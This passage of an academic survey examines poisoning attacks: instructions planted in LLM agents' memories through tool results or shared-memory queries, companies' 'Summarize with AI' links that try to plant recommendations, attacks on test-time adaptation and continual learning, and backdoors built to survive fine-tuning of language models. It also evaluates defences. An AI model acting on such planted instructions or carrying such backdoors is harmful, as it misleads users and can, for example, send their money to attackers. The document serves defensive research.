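Yang and colleagues built 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. In each run they added one malicious instruction to one tool result, usually in the first session, and then gave the agent up to 59 additional ordinary tasks. The instruction might be to send a certain email or to transfer $10 to a certain account. The attacker did nothing else, so the instruction could reach later sessions only through memory.

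The researchers also had a second model rewrite the instructions to suit each memory system. The next table shows the results of the rewritten versions for an agent running GPT-5.6-Luna, on the 93 sequences that stay within one kind of work.

| Memory system | Runs in which the memory stored the instruction | Later tasks in which it came back | Runs in which the agent obeyed at once | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed |
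|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 19% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 4% | 9% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 26% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 10% | 21% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 25% | 30% |

With every memory system, the agent obeyed more often in later tasks than in the session where it first read the instruction. A security test that measured only the immediate response would have greatly underestimated the attack. The original instructions, before rewriting, showed the opposite pattern, with agents obeying immediately in 21% to 25% of runs and in 8% to 21% of later tasks.

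The attack was weaker when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, because the old notes competed with the poisoned ones for retrieval. Agents then obeyed the poisoned notes in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and agents with Letta never did. Still, an agent with Memora obeyed at least once in 45% of these runs, and one wrong payment may be enough for the attacker.

The instructions in MemoryDojo are commands, whereas the sentence about the library is just a false statement. Dash and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, with 3,240 test cases and the same language model in each. They first checked whether the attacker's content reached the memory, and then whether it affected a later session. For plausible false facts, the two agents gave very different results:

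- OpenClaw stored 8% of them and later used 6% of those, so the attack worked from start to finish about 0.5% of the time.
- HERMES stored 65% and later used 42% of those, or about 27% overall.

HERMES saves information much more freely than OpenClaw. It also copies its memory into the model's standing instructions at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. Dash and colleagues conclude that the habits that make an agent good at long tasks also make it easier to poison. The exact rates may not carry over to other models. In many test cases, the researchers also gave the attacker's text to the agent directly instead of having it fetch the text with a tool.

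### An attacker who only asks questions

In these experiments the attacker plants text somewhere and waits for the agent to read it. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who is just another user of the same agent. The attack, MINJA, assumes that all users share one memory, where the agent stores past questions and its reasoning. For each new question, the agent retrieves the most similar records and uses them as worked examples.

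One target was an agent that answers questions about hospital records. The attacker asks about patient A in a way that leads the agent to reason that A's data are now stored under patient B, and the agent saves this reasoning. When a doctor later asks for A's prescriptions, the agent retrieves the saved reasoning, follows it and returns B's prescriptions.

Across three agents, which handled hospital records, online shopping and general knowledge questions, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced the intended false reasoning. The attack then succeeded on 76.8% of the victims' questions. This success rate ranged from 57% for swapping patients in one hospital database to 99% for redirecting purchases in one version of the shopping agent. In a further test on that hospital database, the rate fell from 69% to 31% when the number of harmless questions from other users rose from 25 to 100.

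The hospital and general knowledge agents saved every answer. The shopping agent saved only answers that the user had approved, but the attacker is the user here, so approval offers little protection. Spammers exploited the same weakness when they marked their own mail as "not spam".

Giving each user a separate memory would remove the attack's main assumption. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could still hijack the victim's account. That is true, but hijacking an account is considerably harder than asking the agent questions.

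### AI recommendation poisoning

Companies have already tried to influence assistants' memories to promote their products. Microsoft (2026) describes a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website, and clicking it opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

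Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 real companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Some of the companies had probably used ready-made tools marketed as a form of search optimisation.

These figures are counts of attempts. Microsoft does not say how many memories changed or how many recommendations shifted as a result, and it notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time. Some behaviour that others had reported in Copilot, Microsoft's own assistant, no longer occurred when Microsoft checked. The report is good evidence that businesses want to write to other people's AI memories, but weaker evidence that they often succeed.

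### Whether memory is learned state

All of these attacks happen after the model has finished training, while people are using the agent, so the stage split clearly classes them as deployment-time attacks. But it puts the sentence about the library in the same class as a prompt injection that spoils one reply and has no lasting effect.

Where memory poisoning falls on the influence axis depends on what counts as part of the learner. If only the weights count, it is exploratory. The wording of the Berkeley definitions favours this view, because they refer to training data and nobody trains a model on the notes. Dong and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that memory records, unlike training data, serve only as examples that the model reads while it answers. Erasing the memory also leaves the model exactly as the provider released it.

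Treating a stored note as part of what the agent has learned may also be too broad, because a calendar entry or a downloaded file that the agent opens later might then count as well.

However, the Berkeley group never limited learning to weights. SpamBayes learns by keeping counts of words, and the sphere detector by updating a mean. A nearest-neighbour classifier, one of the oldest kinds of learning system, only stores labelled examples during training, then labels a new input by looking up the stored examples most like it. The hospital agent works similarly when it retrieves the four most similar past questions and imitates the answers. Anyone who slipped false examples into a nearest-neighbour classifier would be a causative attacker, so it would be strange to classify MINJA as exploratory. Some developers already describe memory as learning. *Forget to Improve* (2026), for example, presents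 the careful selection of an agent's memories as a form of continual learning.

A weights-only rule also fits some newer designs poorly. Lin and colleagues mention MemT-1.0, a system that stores its memory in a matrix. Each update changes the matrix but not the trained parameters. Under that rule, an attack that corrupts the matrix would count as exploratory, even though the matrix preserves past experience much as updated weights would.

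The worry about calendars and files is harder to answer. Lin and colleagues describe another experiment, in which researchers gave agents harmful goals and switched off their memory. Some agents passed the goals to later agents through shared files. Files can evidently serve as memory, so a defender should treat them as part of the state if the agent writes them and later acts on them. The boundary therefore depends on how an agent uses its files, which may be hard to establish in advance.

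"Causative" is the better label, because the harm depends on a lasting change the system made in response to the attacker's data. But two people who know exactly how the agent works could still disagree about this label, while they could hardly disagree about the stage of the attack. The label is more useful if defences against poisoned training data also work on poisoned memories.

### Checking entries before the agent stores them

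Checking each record before it enters the memory is the closest counterpart to screening training data. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested such checks on 1,227 cases with ten language models. The cases have three levels of difficulty. At the first level, a single record states a falsehood outright. At the second, the attacker spreads the falsehood over several records that look harmless separately and mislead the agent only when it retrieves them together. At the third, a record has no effect until a particular subject comes up, such as the monthly accounts.

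The table shows how often the agent gave the answer the attacker wanted, averaged over the ten models.

| Defence | Single record | Several records | Dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Consistency check before storage | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Preference for reliable sources at retrieval | 44% | 17% | 72% |
| Several defences combined | 4% | 12% | 14% |

The check before storage nearly eliminated the simplest attack but was much less effective against the other two. RONI had a similar weakness against the focused attack on SpamBayes. In this respect, poisoned memories behave like poisoned training data, so classifying the attack as causative helps a defender find the right kind of check and its known weakness.

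Prompt injection filters, which a defender following the stage split would choose, catch only some attacks on memory. The best of the four that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of attacks with explicit signs, such as a command to remember something, but only 43% of those without. A sentence about library hours gives such a filter little to detect. Retraining two of the filters on memory attacks and adapting a third did not help much.

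A person could also approve each entry. *memorywire*, a proposed standard for agent memories (Munirathinam, 2026), allows a new entry to stay hidden from retrieval until a reviewer has compared it with the existing memory and accepted it. This should stop a strange payment rule, but it would not reliably stop the library sentence unless the reviewer knew the opening hours. Few users would want to approve every note their assistant takes.

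Memory also allows defences that have no real counterpart for weights. *The Price of Safety* (2026) sorts defences by whether they act when the agent writes an entry, when it reads one, or just before an entry affects a decision. A memory system can leave out certain notes for one answer, whereas a developer cannot easily make a neural network ignore certain training examples for one answer. In tests by Gao and colleagues, favouring reliable sources at retrieval worked better against scattered records than the check before storage did.

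### Recording where an entry came from

A memory system can also store the source of each entry, called its provenance, and trust some sources more than others. In *Forget to Improve*'s experiments with small language models, attacks succeeded about 80% of the time when the system judged entries only by how useful they seemed. When it also considered their source, no attack succeeded, even with 15 poisoned entries. If the attacker could forge the source, attacks with 15 entries succeeded 30% of the time.

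Judging an entry by its content is less safe. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that a false entry could get a high trust score just by sounding confident. The paper proposes computing one score from the source and another from the content, then using the lower.

*Utility Under Attack* (2026) discusses Louck's argument that a provenance label can be lost or upgraded to a more trusted one, for instance when the agent summarises an untrusted page and the memory system records the summary as the agent's own work. Cryptographic signatures don't solve this. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) notes that a signature proves an authorised component wrote an entry, but the entry may still be false. A hijacked plugin with write permission would produce valid signatures.

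The "Summarize with AI" buttons create a similar problem. They put the company's words in the user's message box, so a simple provenance system would probably record the user as the source and give those words the highest trust.

Even when a sentence is correctly labelled with its source, the system must still decide whether to trust it. A cautious system might reject the sentence about the library because it came from the café's page, but the same rule would reject true and useful facts from ordinary websites. Lin and colleagues report an experiment in which stronger penalties for untrusted sources could restore accuracy but could also exclude legitimate evidence.

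### Deletion and rollback

Once a defender has found a poisoned entry, memory is easier to repair than weights. In the library example, the user can open the assistant's settings and delete one sentence. Microsoft recommends that users review their saved memories and remove any they do not recognise. Gao and colleagues measured the effect of removal by rerunning poisoned cases with the attacker's records excluded from retrieval. Between 89% and 96% of the wrong answers became correct, depending on difficulty. This is the comparison between $s_t$ and $\tilde{s}_t$ from the introduction, made without retraining.

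Unlike the experimenters, an ordinary user usually doesn't know which records to remove. Chen and colleagues tested a more realistic repair on 24 combinations of agent, memory system and language model. After poisoning the memory, they gave the agent a general prompt that did not identify the bad entry. Agents removed or neutralised the poison in 86% of cases, but kept all the good memories they were supposed to preserve in only 63%. They did both in 56%.

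The results ranged from 21% to 93%, and both extremes came from the same memory system, A-MEM, with different agents and models. A defender therefore cannot tell from the storage software alone how well a memory can recover.

Poison can also spread to new entries, because an agent that acts on a bad note may write another note about what it did. In MemoryDojo, when the rewritten instructions reappeared in a task, they came from at least one such later entry 37% to 63% of the time. Deleting the first entry would leave these copies in place. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment on agents that learn new skills from old ones, in which removing the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing everything derived from those skills recovered more, but not all of it.

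Tracing every derived note makes deletion more thorough but can destroy a lot of good material. Lin and colleagues cite tests of LinEra, a system that makes a note unreadable when somebody deletes any of its recorded sources. Deleting 1% of the conversation erased 73% of the notes when each note summarised a whole session, but only 3.8% when each covered four turns. Smaller notes are easier to repair because each draws on fewer sources.

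Some systems make even a single deletion difficult. According to Munirathinam, the memory framework Cognee does not give outside programs the identifiers they need to delete individual records. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examines a different problem, in which a memory store deliberately keeps records it has marked as revoked.

If a defender knows roughly when the attack happened but not which entries it affected, restoring an earlier copy of the memory may be simpler. The agent then loses everything useful it has learned since, as a language model does when its provider goes back to old weights. An old copy may also contain information that the user has since asked the system to delete. Lin and colleagues therefore require that

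$$L(\text{rollback}(M_t, t_0)) = P_t(L(M_{t_0})),$$

where $t_0$ is the time of the earlier copy, $L$ is the part of the memory in active use, and $P_t$ removes whatever current deletion and access rules forbid. In words, the user should get the old memory back without the items they have since deleted.

### How long a poisoned memory lasts

A poisoned entry that isn't removed may keep its influence or gradually lose it. In MemoryDojo's mixed sequences of tasks, agents with four of the memory systems obeyed the attacker less often as sessions passed. With Letta, the rate of obedience stayed at about 15% after more than 30 sessions, probably because Letta includes its core blocks in the model's input every time. Classifying the attack as causative correctly implies that the damage can outlast it, but a defender has to know the retrieval rules to estimate for how long.

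The label also gives an investigator reason to check earlier sessions, as it did with the rating attack. This attack may be easier to trace, because a model's weights do not show which rating produced an answer, but a log of the retrieved text $c_t$ would contain the false sentence about the library. The investigator could trace that sentence to the café's page if the system recorded its source.

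Deletion and rollback do not undo actions the agent has already taken outside its memory. If it has sent money to the wrong account, restoring the memory prevents another such payment but does not recover the money already sent.

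## Models that keep updating their weights after deployment

The agents in the previous section kept notes, but their weights stayed fixed. Other models change their weights while in use. In test-time adaptation, the model adjusts itself to the unlabelled inputs it is receiving, usually to cope with a change in conditions, such as fog in front of a camera. In continual learning, a model trains on a sequence of tasks, with methods meant to keep it from forgetting the earlier ones. In both cases, an input that arrives after deployment can become training data for the model that handles the next input.

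*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) observes that this research has mainly used relatively small models, such as image classifiers. Some methods do update language models in use. TLM, for example, trains the model to predict the next token in the prompts it receives. The survey excludes the temporary state that a language model builds up while it writes an answer, unless feedback explicitly updates that state. It also excludes feedback that a provider stores for a separate training run, like the ratings of chat assistants discussed earlier. The attacks on adaptation described below all target image classifiers, so their success rates may not apply to language models.

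### One step of test-time adaptation

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced a simple method that uses the normalisation layers found in many image classifiers. For each feature $x$ inside the network, such a layer subtracts a mean $\mu$, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad x' = \gamma \bar{x} + \beta.$$

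In an ordinary classifier, all four numbers are fixed after training. Tent changes them in use:

1. A batch of unlabelled images arrives, and Tent calculates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from this batch.
2. The model predicts a label for each image, using the new $\mu$ and $\sigma$.
3. Tent measures the uncertainty of each prediction by its entropy, $H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$.
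4. It changes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ slightly to lower the average entropy, for example $\gamma \leftarrow \gamma - \eta\, \partial H/\partial \gamma$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
5. The next batch arrives, and the model uses the new $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, and the rest stay fixed. Because Tent has no labels, it can only make predictions more confident, which helps if confident predictions are usually right. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recalculating $\mu$ and $\sigma$ alone. But when Wang and colleagues used Tent to adapt a classifier of handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, its error rate rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

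### Changing the labels of other people's images

Batch statistics let one image affect how a model processes the others, whereas an ordinary classifier handles each image separately. Suppose a feature has the values 4, 5, 5 and 6 in four users' images. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so normalisation turns the 6 into about +1.41. If an attacker adds a fifth image with the value 15, the mean rises to 7 and the standard deviation to about 4.05, and the same 6 becomes about −0.25. The rest of the network then receives a different signal for that user's image, even though the image itself hasn't changed.

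*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) presented the first attack on test-time adaptation, which uses this effect. The attacker designs a few images that make the model give a chosen wrong label to another user's image in the same batch. The attacker has no access to the training data but knows the model's current weights and can read the other images in the batch.

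With ten malicious images in a batch of 200, the attack succeeded in 93% to 99% of trials on ImageNet-C, depending on the adaptation method. On CIFAR-10-C, which has much smaller images in ten classes, the attack succeeded in 83% to 93% of trials with 40 malicious images. The attacker can also aim for general disruption; using 20 malicious images raised Tent's error rate on the benign ImageNet-C images from 45% to 75%.

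These attacks worked by changing $\mu$ and $\sigma$. To save computation, Wu and colleagues designed most of the malicious images as if $\gamma$ and $\beta$ would stay the same. The targeted attacks were most effective against a method that recalculates only $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

One of their defences mixes the batch statistics with those from training:

$$\bar{\mu} = \tau \mu_{\text{train}} + (1-\tau)\mu_{\text{batch}},$$

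and similarly for the variance. With $\tau = 0.6$ and a base model trained to resist disguised inputs, the success rate for 20 malicious images on ImageNet-C fell to about 20%. An attacker with more images could still do better. Adapting to each image separately would prevent the attack altogether, but Wu and colleagues note that such methods usually perform worse.

### Attackers with less access

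An attacker who can read other customers' images and the model's current weights is close to being an insider. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) assumes a weaker attacker, who knows only the original weights, for instance because the model is public, and sees only his own images and the service's answers to them. He uses those answers to keep a private copy of the changing model roughly up to date, and designs his images on that copy. He also has to attack while other people are using the service, whereas an earlier attack poisoned the model before adaptation began.

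The experiment used two kinds of malicious image. One makes the model very uncertain, which causes large weight updates. The other makes the model confidently wrong, so a filter for uncertain images won't remove that image. The table shows error rates on honest users' images from CIFAR-10-C. Without adaptation, the error rate was 43.8%.

| Adaptation method | Protection built into the method | No attack | Wu and colleagues' attack, with less access | Uncertain images | Confidently wrong images |
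|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | None | 19.7% | 26.0% | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| EATA | Skips unreliable images | 18.0% | 18.9% | 29.7% | 45.2% |
| CoTTA | Averages weights over time | 16.5% | 17.7% | 17.5% | 18.1% |

Both new attacks made Tent perform worse than a model that never adapted, but they barely affected CoTTA. The attack by Wu and colleagues lost most of its effect when the attacker had less access. Su and colleagues concluded that earlier work may have overestimated the danger, at least for the better methods.

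They also added protections to plain entropy minimisation one at a time. Ignoring uncertain images was a weak defence by itself, reducing the error rate from 73.9% to 35.9% under the first attack but only from 54.1% to 46.2% under the second. Also requiring similar predictions for altered copies of the same image brought the two rates down to 20.1% and 24.0%, and averaging the weights over time brought both close to 20%.

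*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) suggests that the stronger protections have limits too. Its attack aims to make a model mislabel only images that carry a trigger, such as a small patch, and treat all others normally. Creating such a backdoor usually requires tampering with the training data or the weights, but here the attacker only submits slightly altered images to a clean model while it adapts. On CIFAR-10-C with Tent, the attack succeeded on 90% of images with one trigger and 79% with another.

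CoTTA's protections reduced the success rate to about 13%, but it rose again to about 41% when the attacker blurred, cropped and flipped images while designing the attack. Nguyen and Nguyen's attack also succeeded about 80% of the time against MedBN, which replaces the batch mean with statistics based on the median. This was presumably because the altered images shift many features a little without producing extreme values. In the small example above, which has one extreme value, MedBN would remove the attack's effect completely, since the median of 4, 5, 5, 6 and 15 is still 5.

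The comparison with backdoors is only partly right. A backdoor normally remains after the attacker has left, but this attack needs the attacker's images and the victim's image in the same batch. The experiments do not show that the model would still respond to the trigger in later batches.

### Temporary and accumulating updates

Tent makes two updates that last for different lengths of time. It recalculates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for every batch, so a distortion of these disappears with the batch. It carries $\gamma$ and $\beta$ forward, so a distortion of these can affect everyone who uses the model later. If $a_t$ stands for the batch statistics and $s_t$ for the scales and shifts, then

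$$a_t = S(x_t, s_t), \qquad o_t = g(x_t, a_t, s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = U(s_t, x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is now a whole batch and $S$ calculates its statistics. An operator can make all updates temporary by restoring the original $s_0$ after each batch. Some other systems update the weights first and then predict labels for the same batch, so a poisoned update can do harm immediately and also remain.

Frequent resets limit both how much an attacker can build up and what the model can learn. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) explain in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* that errors accumulate in long-running adaptation even without an attacker, until the model predicts the same few classes for every input. A full reset removes useful knowledge along with these errors, so they propose resetting only parts of the model, and only when it seems close to collapse. This is sensible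 for accidental errors, but an attacker could try to avoid the warning signs. Nguyen and Nguyen, for example, designed their attack to leave the overall distribution of predicted labels almost unchanged.

It is also hard to test an adapted model for poisoning. Bursztein's golden dataset, described earlier, would show whether the model had got worse on familiar examples. But *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022) found that Tent loses accuracy on ordinary clean images as it adapts to damaged ones, and loses more when it keeps its updates than when it resets. A drop on the golden dataset could therefore be a normal side effect of adaptation, and the operator has no labels for the new images to help distinguish it from poisoning.

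### One step of continual learning

In continual learning, the updates are meant to accumulate. The model receives a data set $D_t$ for each task $t$ and normally cannot go back to the earlier ones. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study a broad family of methods with the update

$$w_t = \arg\min_w \Big[\, L_t(w) + \tfrac12\,(w-w_{t-1})^\top H_t\,(w-w_{t-1}) \Big].$$

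The first term, $L_t(w)$, is the average error that a model with weights $w$ makes on the examples of the new task. The second term penalizes moving away from the previous weights $w_{t-1}$, and the matrix $H_t$ sets how heavily each change counts. A large penalty protects old skills but slows learning of new ones.

A model with a single weight shows what this does to poison. If the error on an example $z$ is $\frac{1}{2}(w-z)^2$, the penalty has strength $h$ and the task's data have mean $m_t$, the update becomes

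$$w_t = \frac{m_t + h\,w_{t-1}}{1+h}.$$

With $h = 3$, the weight moves a quarter of the way towards the new mean. Suppose honest tasks always have mean 0, and an attacker shifts one task's mean to 1. The weight moves to 0.25, then falls to about 0.06 after five honest tasks. But if the attacker poisons one task in five indefinitely, the weight averages 0.2 in the long run. A larger $h$ makes the weight fluctuate less but does not lower that average.

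Hu and Duan proved more generally that, for some problems, no method in this family can guarantee that the model converges to the best one if an attacker keeps poisoning a fixed fraction of the tasks and shifts the data in a consistent direction. This holds even if all the honest tasks come from the same distribution, because the defender doesn't know that they do and the attacker's shift looks like a genuine change in the task. The operators of the anomaly detectors had the same difficulty telling poison from legitimate changes in traffic.

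The defender has a better chance if the attacker poisons only a limited number of tasks, even very heavily, because the defender can look for suspiciously large changes in the weights. However, a large change may also come from an honest task correcting a model corrupted earlier. Hu and Duan's check compares the two most recent updates in a way that cancels the influence of older tasks, and they prove that it restores convergence when the number of poisoned tasks is limited. They also give a guarantee against frequent poisoning, provided the noise is limited and has no consistent direction.

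### One poisoned task and backdoors that last

Poisoning the data for one task can damage a model's performance on unrelated tasks. In *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who supplies the data for one task and cannot see the model or any other task. They split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five tasks of two classes each, and CIFAR-100 into one task of 50 classes followed by five tasks of ten. They attacked two learning methods, LwF and EWC, which keep no examples from earlier tasks.

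Pawlak and colleagues studied attacks that poison training data with ordinary image damage, such as blur, but leave the labels correct. In one version, the attacker damages images in every class of the task. In another, the attacker damages images in only half of the classes, so that the model learns to tell classes apart by the damage instead of by what the images show. They found that such attacks made the model worse both at tasks it had already learned and at those it learned afterwards.

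The damage depended on training in sequence. A model trained on all the CIFAR-10 classes together, with the same part of the data poisoned, performed no worse on the other classes. Training in sequence also changes what a "poison rate" means. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, one task is only a fifth of all the data, but the attacker may control every image in it. Defences that look for a small minority of bad examples, as Antidote did, then have no clean majority in that task to compare them with.

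Pawlak and colleagues suggest saving the weights before each task and testing the model for poisoning afterwards. If the test detects poisoning, the defender restores the saved weights and the model skips the task. The test measures how much the task changed the network's internal activations, with a threshold set from an early task that the defender assumes is clean. If the test flags a clean task, the model never learns that skill.

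The forgetting that operators try to prevent can also help them, because repeated updates can gradually erase an ordinary backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) describes this effect and proposes hiding a backdoor in the parts of the network that change least. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) studies the same problem in language models that users keep fine-tuning after release. Its method, P-Trojan, plants a backdoor that training on clean tasks is less likely to suppress. In tests on models from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3 families, the backdoor persisted at a rate of over 99% across various sequences of tasks, with no loss of accuracy on clean tasks. Further training on clean data is therefore not a reliable way to remove a backdoor.

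### Prediction with experts

The Berkeley group had already described a learner that updates continuously. In their 2010 article, Barreno and colleagues proposed a game in which a defender combines the predictions of several "experts". For a spam filter, one expert might judge words, another the sender's reputation and a third the links in the message. In round $k$:

1. The defender updates the rule $h_k$ for combining the experts' predictions, based on their past performance.
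2. The attacker chooses the distribution $P_k$ of the next example.
3. An example $x_k$ with true label $y_k$ comes from $P_k$. Each expert $m$ makes a prediction $g_{m,k}$, and the defender combines them into $\hat{y}_k$.
4. The defender pays the cost $C(x_k, \hat{y}_k, y_k)$ and uses the result in the next update.

The earlier games had separate distributions for training and evaluation. This game uses a single distribution for both, because each example first tests the current rule and then helps determine the next one.

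The defender's performance is measured by regret, which is the total cost minus what the best single expert would have paid over the same $K$ rounds:

$$R_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K} C(x_k,\hat{y}_k,y_k) - \min_m \sum_{k=1}^{K} C(x_k,g_{m,k},y_k).$$

In some versions of the game, the defender can guarantee that the regret grows more slowly than $K$, so the average regret per round approaches zero. A standard strategy is to follow one expert at random in each round, with lower probabilities for experts that have made more mistakes. If each mistake adds 1 to the loss and there are $M$ experts, this strategy can keep the expected regret below $\sqrt{(K/2)\ln M}$. With ten experts and 10,000 messages, that limit is about 107 more mistakes than the best expert makes.

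The randomness matters because an attacker who cannot predict the defender's choice of expert cannot make the defender wrong every time. Suppose one expert always predicts spam, the other always predicts ham, and the defender combines them by a fixed rule that the attacker knows. The attacker can then always send a message that the rule will misclassify. The defender is wrong on all $K$ messages, while the better expert is wrong on at most half of them, so the regret is at least $K/2$.

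A low-regret guarantee holds even if the attacker chooses all the data. To do lasting damage, he has to find attacks that work against every expert. The defender can also add a new expert when a new attack appears.

A defender with low regret can still make many mistakes. If the best expert misses 30% of the spam, the defender may miss slightly more than that and still satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee also limits only the total number of mistakes, so the extra ones could all fall in the week when the attacker sends his most harmful messages.

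Regret compares the defender with experts that faced the same attacked data, whereas the test for causative attacks compares the outcome with what would have happened without the attacker's data. If all the experts retrain on poisoned traffic and learn to accept floods, the regret may be zero even though the attack has succeeded completely. The defender also needs the true label after each round, which is not available in test-time adaptation.

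### Classifying the path of an attack

Attacks on these models are hard to classify by stage because no clear boundary separates training from deployment. Su and colleagues call their attack "test-time data poisoning", and Hu and Duan describe theirs as poisoning in the training phase, but in both cases the attacker supplies data that changes the weights of a model in operation. Continual learning has separate periods of training, so the operator knows when to save a copy of the weights, but these periods don't divide the time before deployment from the time after it.

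The influence axis can still distinguish harm that works through an update from harm that does not. However, the same input can do both. As *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) notes, malicious examples can affect both current predictions and future updates. The label therefore has to describe a path from the input to the harm. One malicious image sent to a model that uses Tent can act along three paths:

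| What the image does | Who gets a wrong label | How long the effect lasts | Influence axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| It looks like something else to the model | The sender | One prediction | Exploratory |
| It distorts $\mu$ and $\sigma$ | Other users in the same batch | One batch | Causative, temporary |
| It distorts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ | Users in later batches | Until a reset, or until later updates undo it | Causative, accumulating |

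The middle row is debatable. If we treat the whole batch as one input, the attacker has changed nothing that the model carries forward, and the attack on the batch statistics is exploratory. But the victim's image is unchanged, and it gets the wrong label because the system has fitted two numbers to the attacker's data. The sphere detector learned in much the same way, by calculating a mean. Niu and colleagues also include normalisation statistics among the things a model can update at test time. "Causative" therefore seems the better term.

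The label gives some guidance on defences. Robust statistics, which protected the traffic detector, are also a natural defence for $\mu$ and $\sigma$, although MedBN did not stop the latest attack. But resetting the model after each batch helps only against accumulating damage. Against temporary damage, the operator could keep different customers' images in separate batches, so that attackers could distort only the statistics for their own images.

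"Causative" also no longer implies that the damage outlasts the attack. If the batch statistics caused a wrong label, the evidence is in the other images from that batch, and the current weights may look normal. If an accumulated update caused it, the malicious image may have arrived weeks earlier, and an investigator would need saved copies of the weights and a record of the batches between them to find it.

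## Prompts and retrieved documents

Even the shortest-lived attack in the previous section changed something in the model, because it distorted the two numbers that normalise a batch. By contrast, a few paragraphs in a language model's input can make it perform a new task or repeat a falsehood while its weights stay fixed and it writes nothing to memory. Such text is the hardest case for the influence axis, because researchers routinely call this process "learning" even though nothing may remain of it after the reply.

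### Learning from examples in a prompt

Suppose a shop uses a language model to sort customers' messages into two queues. Instead of training the model, the shop puts four sorted messages in the prompt, followed by a new one:

| Message | Queue |
|---|---|
| My parcel never arrived. | 2 |
| Do you sell gift cards? | 1 |
| The kettle leaks. | 2 |
| What time do you open? | 1 |
| The lamp came broken. | ? |

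A capable model will answer 2, because the examples suggest that complaints go in queue 2. Picking up a task from the input is called in-context learning. If an attacker swaps the numbers in the four examples, the model will probably put the lamp complaint in queue 1.

*When Context Sticks* (2026) describes a common view, dating from the work on GPT-3, that models learn in two loops. The outer loop is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights over a wide range of tasks. The inner loop runs while the model processes a prompt, and adapts the model's internal signals to the examples in the prompt without changing any weights. Whether corrupting those examples is a causative attack depends on whether the inner loop counts as learning.

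### The argument that corrupted examples are causative

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how close the inner loop can come to training. Take a model that predicts $y$ from $x$ by the rule $\hat{y} = Wx$. Given $N$ examples, one step of gradient descent on the squared error changes the weights by

$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top,$$

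where $\eta$ is the step size. If $W$ starts at zero, the prediction for a new input after this step is

$$\hat{y}_{\text{new}} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i^\top x_{\text{new}}).$$

A language model can get the same result without changing $W$. Its self-attention layers combine information from different parts of the input, so one layer can compare the new input with each example and add up the examples' answers, weighted by similarity, as the second formula does. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a simplified attention layer with suitable weights exactly reproduces the gradient step.

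For instance, let the examples be (1, 2) and (2, 4), with $\eta = 0.4$. The gradient step sets $W$ to 2, so the prediction for $x = 3$ is 6. The attention layer adds 1.2 from the first example and 4.8 from the second, and also gets 6. If an attacker changes the second example to (2, −4), both methods give −3.6. With gradient descent, the attacker has poisoned a training set, which is plainly causative. It seems odd to call the attack on the attention layer exploratory when it uses the same corrupted example and produces the same error.

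Small attention-only models trained on regression problems produced results that closely matched those of gradient descent. The researchers even use the terms "training data" and "in-context data" interchangeably.

Some security researchers also treat the two alike. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (2024) describes altering the examples in a prompt as data poisoning that harms the learning process. In *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), the attacker controls the examples that a service puts before every user's request. The service classifies texts as positive or negative, and the attacker adds the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" to some of the negative examples. Their labels remain correct, but the model may now associate the sentence with a negative label. One corrupted prompt can therefore affect all users, much as a poisoned training set would.

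### Doubts about the likeness to training

The proof shows that an attention layer can imitate gradient descent, but not that real language models do so. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that the construction needs very unusual weights. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the matrices would have to be zero, but LLaMA-7B's actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero. The small models in such experiments were also trained on sequences of regression examples, whereas language models are trained on ordinary text.

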